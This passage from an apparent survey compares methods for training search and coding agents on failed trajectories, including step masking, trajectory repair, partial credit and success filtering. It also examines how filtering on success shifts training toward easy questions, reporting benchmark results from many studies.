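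In one of their examples, the agent must find the total points scored in a snooker match, identified by clues about the players' scoring, the year the loser turned professional and the referee. The agent settles on the 2021 UK Championship final, in which Zhao Xintong beat Luca Brecel, before checking the clues. It later uses the year Zhao turned professional to satisfy the clue about the loser. Most auditors without DRIFT flagged that contradiction but missed the premature choice that caused it. A student model trained on the spans they did not flag would still learn to commit to a match too early.

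On 1,000 test trajectories, DRIFT's best F1 score was 54.9, compared with 21.9 when the same model simply read the trajectory and listed the errors. F1 combines the share of flagged spans that are real errors with the share of real errors that the method flags. DRIFT identified the first error in at most 24.1% of trajectories, and in 12.0% of the harder ones. This is a serious weakness for developers who want to keep only the steps before the first mistake.

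Liang and colleagues aim to identify one critical step per trajectory, which they define as the earliest decision that established the failure and whose correction would have made the right answer attainable. Their method, SearchAuditor, audits each trajectory in three ways. It reads the trajectory as a whole, works backwards from the clues the agent never confirmed, and works forward from the start against a minimal plan. In a further call, the model compares the three reports with the surrounding evidence and chooses a step. SearchAuditor is told that the search failed but is not given the correct answer.

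With GPT-5.5, SearchAuditor found the exact critical step in 44.9% of trajectories and came within the annotators' tolerance in 58.7%. The best simpler methods reached 39.0% and 51.9%. The test set includes only failures whose cause the annotators could identify from the trajectory, so accuracy on unselected failures would probably be lower. The critical error fell in the final third of the trajectory in 45.9% of cases, and a developer who cut these trajectories just before the error would keep most of their steps.

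### Withholding training from bad steps

A developer can also keep the whole trajectory and mask the loss on its bad steps. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on software repair. A critic model reads each failed trajectory and labels its steps as good, unnecessary or harmful. The loss mask covers the harmful steps and the tool results, so if the teacher later corrects a mistake, the student trains on the correction but not on the mistake.

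The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed trajectories from an existing dataset. Labeling the failures with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $660. The table shows each student's results over repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

| Training data | Issues solved per run | Issues solved at least once in seven runs |
|---|---|---|
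| 5,000 failures | 28.5% | 42.3% |
| 5,000 failures, harmful steps masked | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| 5,000 successes | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| Successes and failures, nothing masked | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| Successes and failures, harmful steps masked in failures | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| Successes and failures, harmful steps masked in both | 29.4% | 41.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the model solved 7.0% of the issues, so it learned a great deal even from unmasked failures. JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, a plain-language account of the same work, attributes this to the model learning how a stronger model reasons and uses tools. But adding unmasked failures to the successes lowered the score by 2.4 points, while adding masked failures raised it by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3).

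That gain is evidence for the method, but it is small. Two students trained on the same data with different random seeds differ by 1.1 points on average. The student trained with masked failures also had twice as many trajectories as the one trained on successes alone, and the original dataset contained nearly 5,000 more successes that the researchers could have added instead. Both students solved 45.8% of the issues at least once in seven runs. The masked failures made the student more reliable on issues it could solve, but they did not increase the share of issues it could solve, which was the main hope for training on failures from hard tasks.

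The critic also identified harmful steps poorly. Slinko and colleagues compared its labels with human labels on 444 steps from 20 trajectories. It caught 28% of the harmful steps, and 40% of the steps it labeled harmful were not. The researchers manually classed up to 24% of the steps in 20 failed trajectories as mistakes, while the critic flagged 7.1% of steps across the 5,000 failures. JetBrains Research notes that a lenient critic leaves mistakes in the data and a strict one discards useful steps, so developers have to tune the balance for each dataset.

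The critic's errors may explain the last row of the table. Masking the steps it rated poorly in successful trajectories coincided with a drop from 32.2% to 29.4%, although random variation could account for part of that. Recipes like that of *Iris*, which masks turns in correct trajectories that a judge rates as poor, could have the same problem. A more reliable signal may avoid it. *SWE-Lego* (2026) masks only the steps that triggered an error message from the terminal, with exceptions for deliberate tests, and gained more than two points on coding tasks. In a web search, though, an error message can reveal a broken tool call but not that the agent has identified the wrong botanist.

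Some developers of research agents choose which steps to emphasise instead of which to hide. *AREX* (2026) found that after training on full trajectories, its model still had much higher loss on key research decisions than on ordinary steps. Further training on those decisions alone, with the earlier steps as context, improved the model's performance on long research tasks. The training of *Motif 3* (2026), a general-purpose model, applies a similar idea to failures, using an early fine-tuned version of the model to pick out failure-prone decisions for the training data. *ABSeeker*'s weighting of steps remains the closest test on browsing.

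### Rewriting a failed trajectory

Masking leaves a failed trajectory without a correct ending. *Guided by Trajectories* (Gong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoTraj, which uses a larger model to write a new trajectory that ends correctly. It covers mathematics and factual questions, using code execution and Wikipedia search as tools.

A 7-billion-parameter model attempted 10,000 questions twice each and got 11,587 of the 20,000 attempts wrong. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then received each question with its failed trajectory and instructions to work out silently where the reasoning went wrong, then write a correct trajectory from scratch. A repair counted if it reached the right answer and scored well on confidence, length and lack of repetition. The larger model repaired 5,687 of the failures, or 49%, along with 1,491 correct but poorly written trajectories. The repairs more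 than doubled the training set, from 5,938 trajectories to 13,116.

This extra data made almost no difference to the average score. After supervised fine-tuning, the student trained with repairs averaged 28.84 on four benchmarks, and the student trained without them averaged 28.77. With repairs, the score rose from 75.8 to 77.6 on school mathematics and from 26.5 to 28.0 on questions that combine several Wikipedia articles, but it fell from 6.7 to 3.3 on a 30-problem competition, a difference of one problem. The small gain on the Wikipedia questions is the most relevant to browsing, but it could come from the larger model's writing as easily as from anything in the failures.

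The repairs also keep little of the original search. The instructions allow at most three tool calls and forbid words such as "maybe" and "probably", and the confidence score penalises signs of doubt. A failed trajectory with useful exploration and honest hesitation therefore becomes short and confident. That may suit simple questions, but a BrowseComp question can require dozens of searches, and the agent has good reason to be unsure during most of them.

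Developers can instead have an agent search again to repair a failed trajectory. *QUEST* (2026), a recipe for research agents, does this for questions with definite answers. When a trajectory falls short, it gives the teacher the detailed evaluation as a hint and asks it to retry. In SearchAuditor, Liang and colleagues make a more targeted repair. They cut a failed trajectory at the step predicted to be critical, add a message explaining what to do differently, and let the agent continue.

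The test used 213 failed searches by Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on a benchmark of questions about recently published facts. Starting again from the question fixed 20 of the failures (9.4%), and resuming with SearchAuditor's advice fixed 37 (17.4%). Resuming from the same step with a general instruction to reconsider fixed only 5.6%.

The last figure counts against the idea that a good beginning is valuable in itself. Without specific advice, the agent did better when it threw away its earlier work than when it built on it. The predicted step is often wrong, so many of these beginnings probably still contained the mistake. Liang and colleagues did not train a student on the repaired searches. A developer who did so would need to remove or mask the advice, since the student will not receive any when it searches by itself.

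### Giving credit for partly met requirements

For some tasks, developers can measure progress without finding the error at all. Logeswaran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-Grained Evaluation*, did this for agents that book hotels and flights. They split each request into requirements, such as a city, an arrival date and a departure date. A judge then checks how many of the n requirements the current page o satisfies:

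CSR(o) = (number of requirements satisfied on page o) / n

The researchers keep each trajectory up to the first step that reaches its highest constraint satisfaction rate (CSR) and discard the rest. If an agent enters the right city and dates and then clicks away from the form, the student model trains only on filling in the form.

An agent may also stop too early, and training on that ending would teach the student to give up. Logeswaran and colleagues therefore rewrite the request to match what the agent achieved. In their example, the agent is asked to find a hotel in New Orleans on 8 February for three people, but it never sets the number of guests or selects a hotel. The new request is only to search for New Orleans hotels on that date, so stopping there is correct.

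Two Llama teacher models produced 150,000 trajectories. About 16,000 met every requirement, while about 65,000 had a usable beginning. The researchers trained a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on different selections of these and tested it on 120 booking tasks across 20 live websites. The model completed 25.0% of the tasks when trained on full successes and 29.9% when trained on the partial trajectories, a difference of about six tasks.

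A cruder method, training on all 150,000 trajectories and then on the successes, did nearly as well. It reached 29.4%, less than one task behind, so most of the improvement in complete bookings may have come from having more data rather than from cutting each trajectory in the right place. Careful selection had a clearer advantage in the share of individual requirements met, 60.2% against 57.2%. Both methods beat training on successes alone, which the mixed training sets in the WebShop and coding experiments did not. Here only 11% of the trajectories had succeeded, and the final round of training on successes may have corrected some bad behavior learned in the first.

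The method depends on the judge reading each page correctly. When Logeswaran and colleagues also showed their judge the agent's past actions, its judgments became too lenient, often treating text the agent had typed as accepted by the website. To reduce such errors in the training data, they kept only examples on which two judge models agreed. Another drawback is that rewriting the requests removes the requirements the agent failed to meet, which turns hard tasks into easier ones.

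Partial credit would be harder to apply to research questions. On a booking form, a correct city is still correct even if the dates are wrong. In the botanist question, all the clues describe one person, so finding the whaler's cook, who matches the clue about having worked on a ship, brings the agent no closer to Brennvik. A score that counted matching clues would reward settling on a candidate who fits only some of them. This is one form of mishandling candidates, which Liang and colleagues found was the most common cause of failed searches, at 27.2%.

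## The case that a correct final answer matters little

Restarts, masks and rewrites are all meant to keep a student from learning the mistakes in a failed trajectory. In *OpenResearcher*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a student on whole failed searches, including their wrong answers, and it scored as well as a student trained only on successes. If that holds generally, the success filter discards a lot of usable data. Failures made up 43% of their trajectories and 59% of the tool calls. Without the filter, developers could also train on questions whose answers nobody knows.

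### How OpenResearcher works

The project started with about 6,000 questions from MiroVerse, a dataset of questions that need long chains of searches. For each question, the researchers searched the web for the question and its reference answer together and saved the most useful pages. They call these pages, about 10,000 in total, gold documents because they contain enough evidence to work out the answers. The researchers then mixed the gold documents into a fixed collection of 15 million ordinary web pages.

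The teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It had tools to search the collection, open a page and find an exact phrase on that page. It attempted each question 16 times. The researchers dropped trajectories that exceeded the context limit, contained malformed tool calls or reached no conclusive answer, which left more than 97,000.

The student was a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from NVIDIA. Supervised fine-tuning on about 55,000 correct trajectories raised its score on BrowseComp-Plus from 20.8% to 54.8%. Its score on BrowseComp, which uses the live web, rose from 10.6% to 26.3%, although it had never trained on live searches.

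Li and colleagues then kept the student, the training recipe and the test the same and changed only the choice of trajectories:

| Training trajectories | BrowseComp-Plus score | Correct answers out of 830 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct only | 54.81% | 455 |
| Incorrect only | 55.06% | 457 |
| Mixed | 54.46% | 452 |

Only five questions separate the best student from the worst, and the researchers warn against reading anything into the order.

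### Why wrong answers might do little harm

Li and colleagues argue that a failed trajectory still teaches the student how to structure a search, in what order to use the tools, how to inspect evidence and when to stop. This is plausible because the final answer is a tiny part of the text the student learns to produce. One failed search in the paper has about 22,000 tokens of reasoning and only about five for its final answer, the name of the wrong musician. Unlike that name, the habit of opening promising pages is also useful on nearly all other questions.

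The earlier gradient formulas point the same way. Without a filter, the SFT update on a teacher's trajectories is

−∇L(θ) = E_{τ∼π_T}[∇ log π_θ(τ|q)]

which pulls the student towards everything the teacher does. If the teacher is much better than the student, that pull is valuable even when many of the trajectories fail. GPT-OSS-120B scored 62.2% on BrowseComp-Plus with the same three tools, about 41 points above the untrained student. Imitation alone could close most of that gap, and filtering could add only what comes from favouring the teacher's better strategies over its worse ones.

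When a model trains on its own unfiltered trajectories, π_T becomes π_θ and the average is zero:

E_{τ∼π_θ}[∇ log π_θ(τ|q)] = Σ_τ ∇π_θ(τ|q) = ∇1 = 0

When a model trains on its own unfiltered trajectories, the first update is zero on average because the model already behaves that way, so in self-training the filter supplies the whole learning signal. The claim that correctness matters little is therefore much more plausible for a strong teacher's trajectories than for a model's own.

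One of the paper's case studies, a failed search by the trained student, shows that such trajectories can contain both good and bad steps. The agent had to identify a musician who, among other clues, had a song shortlisted as the campaign song of a US presidential candidate. By its twelfth turn, it had opened a news report that listed a KT Tunstall song as an option for Hillary Clinton's campaign, and it repeated Tunstall's name in its reasoning. It then read that Céline Dion had won the contest and mistook her for the shortlisted artist. After 77 more turns of trying to fit Dion to the other clues, it answered Dion with 92% confidence.

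The first twelve turns would make a good demonstration, but the rest show an agent sticking with a bad candidate, and that fault spans far more than five tokens. Failed trajectories also seem to be poor examples of when to stop, since half of those in the training data used 79 or more tool calls before giving a wrong answer.

### Other differences between the correct and incorrect sets

The two sets differ in much more than their final answers:

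| | Correct trajectories | Incorrect trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all trajectories | 56.7% | 43.3% |
| Average tool calls | 38.4 | 71.7 |
| Median tool calls | 24 | 79 |
| Average searches | 22.1 | 48.8 |
| Average pages opened | 13.4 | 19.6 |

Most of the extra calls in failed trajectories are searches, which Li and colleagues interpret as the teacher repeatedly rewording its query without getting closer. Failures also came disproportionately from hard questions, with nearly half from questions the teacher almost never solved. The student trained on failures therefore practised on harder questions and longer searches. That practice could have offset the harm from wrong answers, so correctness may matter even though the comparison doesn't show it.

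Trajectory length alone is unlikely to have helped. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compared the shortest and longest successful trajectories for the same command-line tasks, and training on the longest ones produced the weaker student. Harder questions are more likely to have made up for the wrong answers. A fairer test would pair correct and incorrect attempts at the same question. With 16 attempts per question, this would be possible for questions the teacher answered correctly only some of the time.

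The sets may also have differed in size, but Li and colleagues give no sizes for the incorrect-only and mixed sets. If they used every available trajectory, the student trained on failures had about 42,000 and the student trained on successes had 55,000. Because failed searches are longer, the smaller set would still have contained about 40% more tool calls. The mixed set would have had 97,000 trajectories yet produced no improvement, which suggests that the student had already learned most of what it could from this teacher. With a few thousand trajectories, the choice between correct and incorrect ones might matter more.

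The comparison also used only one student and one accuracy score. On 830 questions, the margin of error for the difference between two scores is roughly three to five points, depending on how often the two students fail the same questions. The result makes a large benefit from filtering unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller one, such as the 2.4 points the student in the software-repair experiment lost when its training data included unmasked failures.

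The incorrect set was also cleaner than an ordinary collection of failures. The researchers had removed trajectories without a conclusive answer and had instructed the teacher to finish only when confident. Most of the remaining failures therefore end with a definite wrong answer, and few if any end with the teacher saying it could not find one. Accuracy would not show how this affects the student, since a confident wrong answer and an honest "I could not find it" both score zero.

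Despite their result, Li and colleagues trained their main model only on correct trajectories. They say verified demonstrations help a model plan without taking shortcuts or stopping too early, but the equal scores don't support that. A better reason might be that correct trajectories are about half as long, so training on them takes less compute.

### When the evidence is missing

A second experiment changed the document collection. Li and colleagues had the teacher attempt the 6,000 questions four times each, with and without the gold documents in the collection:

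| | With gold documents | Without gold documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-document hit rate | 29.54% | 1.73% |
| Teacher's trajectories with a correct answer | 56.86% | 43.81% |
| Student's BrowseComp-Plus score | 54.81% | 6.35% |

Without the gold documents, the teacher still answered correctly 44% of the time, from other pages or from memory. But the student trained in this condition scored 6.35%, far below the 20.8% it had scored before any training. It may have learned that search results have little to do with the answer.

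This suggests that encountering useful evidence during the search matters more than whether the final answer is correct. However, the experiment changed the teacher's success rate as well as the evidence. The score of 54.81% is also identical to that of the main model, which trained on 16 attempts per question. If the researchers reused that result, the two students trained on different amounts of data. The collapse is surprisingly large, given that the hit rate fell by only 28 percentage points. Repeating the training would show whether something else had gone wrong.

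On BrowseComp-Plus, searches that opened a gold document ended in a correct answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those that opened none. Li and colleagues' figures also imply that about 85% of failed searches had a gold document in their results, but only about 20% opened one. A filter could therefore keep trajectories in which the teacher opened a gold document, regardless of its answer. No student in the paper was trained on such a selection, so its value is untested.

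Liang and colleagues give a reason to expect useful material in failures chosen this way. In 83% of the failed searches that retrieved the correct answer word for word, the agent retrieved it at or before the critical mistake.

Some developers already select trajectories by behaviour. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) scores 80,000 trajectories, with 80% of the weight on how the agent forms candidate answers and 20% on whether it avoids settling on one too early. It keeps the 10,000 with the highest scores without checking whether their answers are correct.

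### Turning failed searches into reading exercises

Failed searches can also be useful without serving as examples to imitate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces*, use the pages an agent collected as material for reading exercises. They had found that 61.6% of the errors in 1,000 failed trajectories involved poor understanding of long texts, such as failing to connect facts from different pages. Their method, DLD-RL, works as follows:

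1. The agent trains briefly on research questions with outcome-reward reinforcement learning, and the researchers keep its trajectories.
2. They replace the search excerpts and page summaries in each trajectory with the full pages, producing a text of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens.
3. If the trajectory failed, they add excerpts and summaries from a successful attempt at the same question, so that the text contains enough evidence for the answer.
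4. The agent trains to answer the question from this text without any search tools, and receives a reward only for the correct answer.
5. It then returns to reinforcement learning with search tools.

The pages from failed searches make harder exercises because they contain more irrelevant and conflicting material. The table shows average scores on three research benchmarks, with the same total number of reinforcement learning steps for DLD-RL and ordinary training:

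| Training method | 4-billion-parameter agent | 9-billion-parameter agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.8 | 37.9 |
| DLD-RL without exercises from failures | 34.4 | 40.2 |
| Full DLD-RL | 35.4 | 41.5 |

Exercises from failures added 1.0 point for the smaller agent and 1.3 for the larger one. Scores on the individual benchmarks typically varied by two to four points between test runs, so these gains are suggestive at best. Both agents did improve, though, and the exercises also added 1.1 and 1.0 points on three tests of reading long texts.

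This result is a reason to keep failed searches, but not to ignore correctness. DLD-RL rewards only correct answers and never trains the agent to copy the failed actions. It also needs at least one successful attempt to fill in the missing evidence, so it offers little help with questions the agent never solves.

### The same comparison in other fields

The closest parallel to OpenResearcher comes from mathematics. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model attempt 3,000 problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 incorrect ones. They then trained student models from several model families on one set or the other. The students trained on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones, and achieved 94.7% of their improvement over the untrained models.

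These sets were similar in size, although the wrong solutions still came more often from hard problems. Yu and colleagues also tested the students on their training problems. A 4-billion-parameter student trained only on wrong solutions improved from 13.1% to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% for one trained only on right solutions. If it had mainly memorised the wrong answers, its score should have fallen. The researchers conclude that the students were mostly learning to organise existing knowledge into long, step-by-step reasoning.

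When a small student model had only 512 right solutions to train on, adding five wrong solutions for every right one raised its score from 20.4% to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of right solutions grew. The parallel with browsing is imperfect, because a slip in arithmetic can make the answer wrong even when the rest of the solution is sound, whereas an agent that chooses the wrong person may spend dozens of turns researching them.

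Results for agents vary more. *SERA* (2026) found that coding agents performed about equally well whether their training data had passed strict checks, loose checks or none. *Harness-Zero* (2026) found a one-point difference on spreadsheet tasks. For command-line agents, filtering hurt performance in Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026), *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* and *Terminal-World* (2026), but made little difference or helped slightly in *Terminal-Universe* (2026). Filtering helped in *Dockerless* (2026), which covers software repair, and in *daVinci-Agency* (2026), which averages five benchmarks, mostly on coding and tool use.

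| Study | Score with unfiltered data | Score with filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Pi and colleagues | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| *Terminal-World*, 8-billion-parameter student | 15.7% | 10.1% |
| *Harness-Zero* | 43.0% | 44.0% |
| *Terminal-Universe*, easier tasks | 56.0% | 56.4% |
| *Terminal-Universe*, harder tasks | 53.2% | 55.4% |
| *Dockerless*, main benchmark | 58.8% | 60.6% |
| *daVinci-Agency* | 20.5% | 42.1% |

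The amount of data explains part of the disagreement. In the two studies where filtering hurt, it removed more than half of the trajectories. *Terminal-World* also tested a set reduced to 2,300 trajectories, the same size as its successes-only set. The student trained on the reduced set scored 12.4%, compared with 10.1% for successes only, a difference of two tasks out of 89. *Terminal-World* suggests that failures help because they cover harder tasks.

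The amount of training data is a weaker explanation for Pi and colleagues' result. An agent trained only on the tasks built from a list of basic skills, just over half of the unfiltered data, scored 12.4%, the same as one trained on the full set. Which tasks survive the filter may therefore matter more than how many trajectories remain.

*Dockerless* controlled for the number of trajectories and found the opposite of *Terminal-World*. Training on its 4,000 highest-rated trajectories gave scores 2.4 to 3.4 points higher on three benchmarks than training on 4,000 random ones, and training on all 16,000 did not improve on the untrained model. A model ranked the trajectories, so the selection may have favoured tidy work as well as correct results.

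Filtering helped most in self-training, where correctness should matter most according to the gradient argument. When GLM-4.6 trained on its own trajectories in *daVinci-Agency*, its average score fell from 40.5% to 20.5% without the filter and rose to 42.1% with it. Under the gradient argument, the first unfiltered update should cause no change on average, so the drop must have another cause, such as overfitting to only 1,181 queries or faults in the trajectories.

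Filtering also helped in experiments on websites. In the larger WebShop test, training the student to copy whole failed trajectories made it worse. In *BrowserForge*, a student trained on raw trajectories scored 24.0%, below the untrained model's 25.7%. Training on filtered trajectories gave 31.0%, and rewriting their reasoning in a consistent style raised the score to 33.3%, which suggests that the form of a demonstration matters as well as its outcome. The raw data in *BrowserForge* included malformed and unfinished trajectories, whereas Li and colleagues had removed these before comparing correct answers with incorrect ones.

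## Whether the filter shifts training toward easy questions

Even if wrong answers do a student little harm, removing them shifts its practice towards questions that the teacher usually solves.

### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a question set has 400 easy questions that the teacher solves 90% of the time, 400 medium ones that it solves half the time, and 200 hard ones that it solves 5% of the time. The table shows the average number of successes each group contributes under different rules.

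| Rule | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 400 | 400 | 200 | 20% |
| One attempt per question | 360 | 200 | 10 | 1.8% |
| 16 attempts, every success kept | 5,760 | 3,200 | 160 | 1.8% |
| 16 attempts, one success kept per question | 400 | 400 | 112 | 12.3% |

Extra attempts alone leave the proportions unchanged, because they multiply every group's successes by 16. Capping each question at one success raises the share of hard questions, because an easy question that the teacher solves 14 times counts only once, while a hard question has 16 chances to be included. The filter still excludes 88 hard questions, and the teacher would need 59 attempts per question to solve 95% of the hard group at least once.

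The recovery also depends on how the 5% average success rate is distributed across the hard questions. If the teacher solved half of them 10% of the time and never solved the other half, one attempt per question would still give 10 successes. But 16 attempts per question would recover only about 81 hard questions instead of 112, and no number of attempts could recover more than 100.

Counting trajectories exaggerates the shift somewhat, because the training loss sums over tokens and hard questions tend to need longer searches. If hard successes were three times as long as the others, the 10 from the single-attempt rule would make up 5% of the text. The solve rates also measure difficulty only for the teacher, and a question that a strong teacher nearly always answers can still be difficult for a small student.

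### How large the shift is in practice

The clearest measurement comes from mathematics. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined MetaMathQA, a dataset whose developers had sampled solutions from GPT-3.5 and kept the correct ones. They looked at its competition problems, which human annotators had sorted into five difficulty levels. The hardest level had the most problems in the original set, but 51.1% of them received no correct new solution, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the solutions in the finished data.

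Browsing questions can vary just as widely in difficulty. The solve rate of OpenResearcher's teacher was near zero on more than 20% of questions and near 100% on about 30%. By the selection formula, the easiest 30% supplied about half of the correct trajectories that Li and colleagues used for their main model, and the hardest fifth supplied almost none. A cap of one success per question would have cut the easiest group's share to about 38%, but it would still have left out the 21% of questions that the teacher failed on all 16 attempts.

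In *AgentBank*, Song, Xiong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same bias in WebShop, the simulated shop. They tested an untrained Llama 2 model on 300 shopping tasks from AgentInstruct, AgentTuning's dataset, for which Zeng and colleagues had kept only GPT-4's fully successful trajectories. The model scored 17.8 on these tasks and 15.8 on WebShop's original test tasks. On 300 tasks from AgentBank, which combines human demonstrations with GPT-4 trajectories that passed a much looser filter, it scored 16.2, close to its 16.0 on the test tasks. The AgentInstruct tasks therefore look slightly easier, though two points is a small difference on samples of this size.

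Training on the 300 AgentInstruct trajectories raised the scores to 72.5 on the training tasks and 62.4 on the test. Models generally do better on tasks they have trained on, so this ten-point gap is not clear evidence of bias. The student trained on AgentBank had a similar gap of 10.5 points. For a fairer comparison, Song and colleagues set aside 50 tasks from each dataset that the students did not train on. They found that AgentInstruct's tasks were easier than the original test, while AgentBank's were about as hard, with scores of 62.3 and 62.8.

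The shift can grow when a model trains repeatedly on its own successes. Ding, Xi and colleagues found in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) that solutions to difficult problems almost vanished over successive rounds. In the example above, if the first round raised the model's solve rate to 95% on easy questions and 70% on medium ones but left it at 5% on hard ones, the next round would yield 380 easy, 280 medium and 10 hard successes. The hard share would fall from 1.8% to 1.5%, even though the model had improved.

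### Whether the shift harms the student

The WebShop experiment showed a bias toward easy questions but almost no drop in score on the original test, where the student trained on AgentInstruct scored only 0.4 points below the one trained on AgentBank. Song and colleagues argue that easy training sets could weaken an agent on new tasks.

There is better evidence of harm in mathematics. Tong and colleagues used one 7-billion-parameter model to generate three training sets of about 590,000 solutions each from the same problems. The first used ordinary rejection sampling. For the second, the model kept trying each problem until it had 40 correct solutions. For the third, the target rose with the share of attempts that failed, up to 192 correct solutions for the hardest problems. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

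| Student | Ordinary sampling | Same target for every problem | Higher targets for harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath, 7 billion | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

The two weaker students gained 3.1 to 4.5 points from training on more hard problems, while the two stronger ones gained about one point or less. Tong and colleagues suggest that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these problems. All four students did slightly worse on a test of school arithmetic when hard problems were favoured than with ordinary sampling.

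These gains required many solutions per problem. When the researchers used ordinary sampling but made sure every hard problem had at least one generated solution, scores on competition problems barely improved. This casts doubt on the usual cap of one success per question in browsing. The cap gives hard questions a fairer share of the data, but one trajectory for each may not be enough training.

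Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026), in *WebGym*, varied the difficulty of web tasks directly. They collected nearly 300,000 tasks and rated each by the number of facts a judge must check: one to three for easy, four to six for medium and seven or more for hard. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted the tasks on live websites and trained only on its own successes. The researchers tested it on 1,167 tasks from websites it had never visited, where it had scored 26.2% before training.

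| Training tasks | Easy : medium : hard | Best test score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted towards harder tasks | 2 : 5 : 3 | 34.5% |
| Easy tasks only | 1 : 0 : 0 | 36.9% |
| Random sample of all tasks | about 25 : 5 : 1 | 38.2% |

A student trained only on easy tasks did better than one trained mostly on harder tasks and one trained only on medium tasks. The student trained on the random sample scored highest overall. Its lead over the easy-only student was clearest on medium test tasks, and the two were about equal on hard ones.

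The starting model, training rule and step limits were the same in all these runs, but the variety of tasks differed. About 80% of WebGym's tasks are easy, so a mix weighted towards harder ones repeats a smaller set of tasks and websites. Bai and colleagues attribute the lower score to this repetition. With the harder mix, performance began to fall after about 36,000 trajectories, while the student trained on easy tasks showed no such decline. A separate run supports their explanation, since keeping the harder mix but removing half of the subject areas lowered the score from 34.5% to 31.0%, about as large an effect as any change in difficulty.

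The differences between mixes are also small. Training on the random sample beat training on easy tasks by 1.3 points, or about 15 test tasks, and each score is the best from its run, which makes chance differences more likely. WebGym rates difficulty by the number of requirements in a task, not by how often a model succeeds. Its hard tasks took 11.9 steps on average and its easy ones 7.8, so even the hard ones are short compared with a BrowseComp question that needs dozens of searches.

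Another experiment by Bai and colleagues suggests that losing some hard successes can be worthwhile. They cut the training step limits for easy, medium and hard tasks from 15, 30 and 45 to 10, 20 and 30. Tighter limits turn some slow successes into failures, but the score rose from 38.2% to 42.9%, and performance on hard test tasks improved substantially. Bai and colleagues think shorter trajectories concentrate training on the most important decisions.

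The mathematics and web results conflict less than they seem to. Tong and colleagues could collect many different correct solutions to each hard problem because a separate, specialised mathematics model wrote them. WebGym's student had to find its own successes, and had less variety to learn from with each step up in difficulty. A shift towards easy questions is therefore most likely to do harm when the student still has much to learn from hard questions and the teacher can supply plenty of successful searches for them. Easy tasks from many websites may be better than repeating a few hard ones.

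OpenResearcher's near-equal scores also argue against a large harm, unless the harder questions in its incorrect set made up for the wrong answers.

### Spending more attempts on hard questions

The direct remedy is to keep sampling until each question has enough successes, as Tong and colleagues did. The number of attempts needed rises steeply for the last few questions. They needed about 5 million attempts to reach the target of 40 solutions for 90% of problems, and more than 15 million to reach the targets for 90% when harder problems had higher ones. To get past 95%, they generated about 150 million attempts, which took 160 days of computing on a single A100 graphics processor.

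An attempt at a browsing question costs far more than an attempt at a mathematics problem. Li and colleagues price the cheaper of two web search services at $1 per thousand requests, and their teacher averaged 22 searches per successful attempt and 49 per failed one. At those rates, collecting 40 successes takes about 44 attempts and $1.10 in search fees for a question with a 90% solve rate, and about 800 attempts and $38 for one with a 5% solve rate. These figures exclude the cost of running the model. Using a local document collection, as OpenResearcher does, avoids the search fees.

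Most developers of search agents instead balance the data by discarding successes on easy questions. *HyperEyes* (2026), a recipe for agents that search with images and text, keeps only the shortest success for each question. This step and its quality checks reduce 271,000 questions to 30,000 trajectories. *MMSearch-OPD* (2026), which also covers images, groups questions by how often an expert model solves them and draws successful trajectories from every group.

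*SlimSearcher* (2026) has the teacher attempt each question four times, drops the questions it always or never solves, and keeps the most efficient success for each of the rest. In the 1,000-question example, this would leave about 138 easy questions, 350 medium ones and 37 hard ones. Hard questions would make up 7.1% of the set, compared with 4.6% if the always-solved questions stayed in. But the rule would discard 163 of the 200 hard questions after only four failures each.

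The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* justifies its version of this rule by the learning signal it provides for policy optimization. That reasoning fits reinforcement learning that compares attempts at the same question, because a group in which every attempt gets the same reward provides no learning signal. It does not apply to supervised fine-tuning, where a student can learn from a single correct trajectory even if the teacher would have succeeded every time.

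Developers can also write harder questions. Reflection, the company behind the open-weight model Beam, generated search questions with a modified version of the InfoSeek pipeline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes these questions as useful early in development but largely too easy by the end of training. But the same filter applies to harder replacements. Adding another 200 hard questions to the example and attempting each one once would yield only 10 more successes, raising the hard share from 1.8% to 3.4%.

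### Helping the teacher with questions it failed

A teacher model that gets help after a failure may succeed without hundreds of unaided attempts. Song and colleagues use answer forcing for some database and programming tasks. They show GPT-4 its failed trajectory and the correct answer, ask for a new trajectory, and run the new actions to check that they work. Human annotators compared 100 of these trajectories for database tasks with ordinary successes. They rated 73 pairs as equal, preferred the forced trajectory in 11, and preferred the ordinary one in 16.

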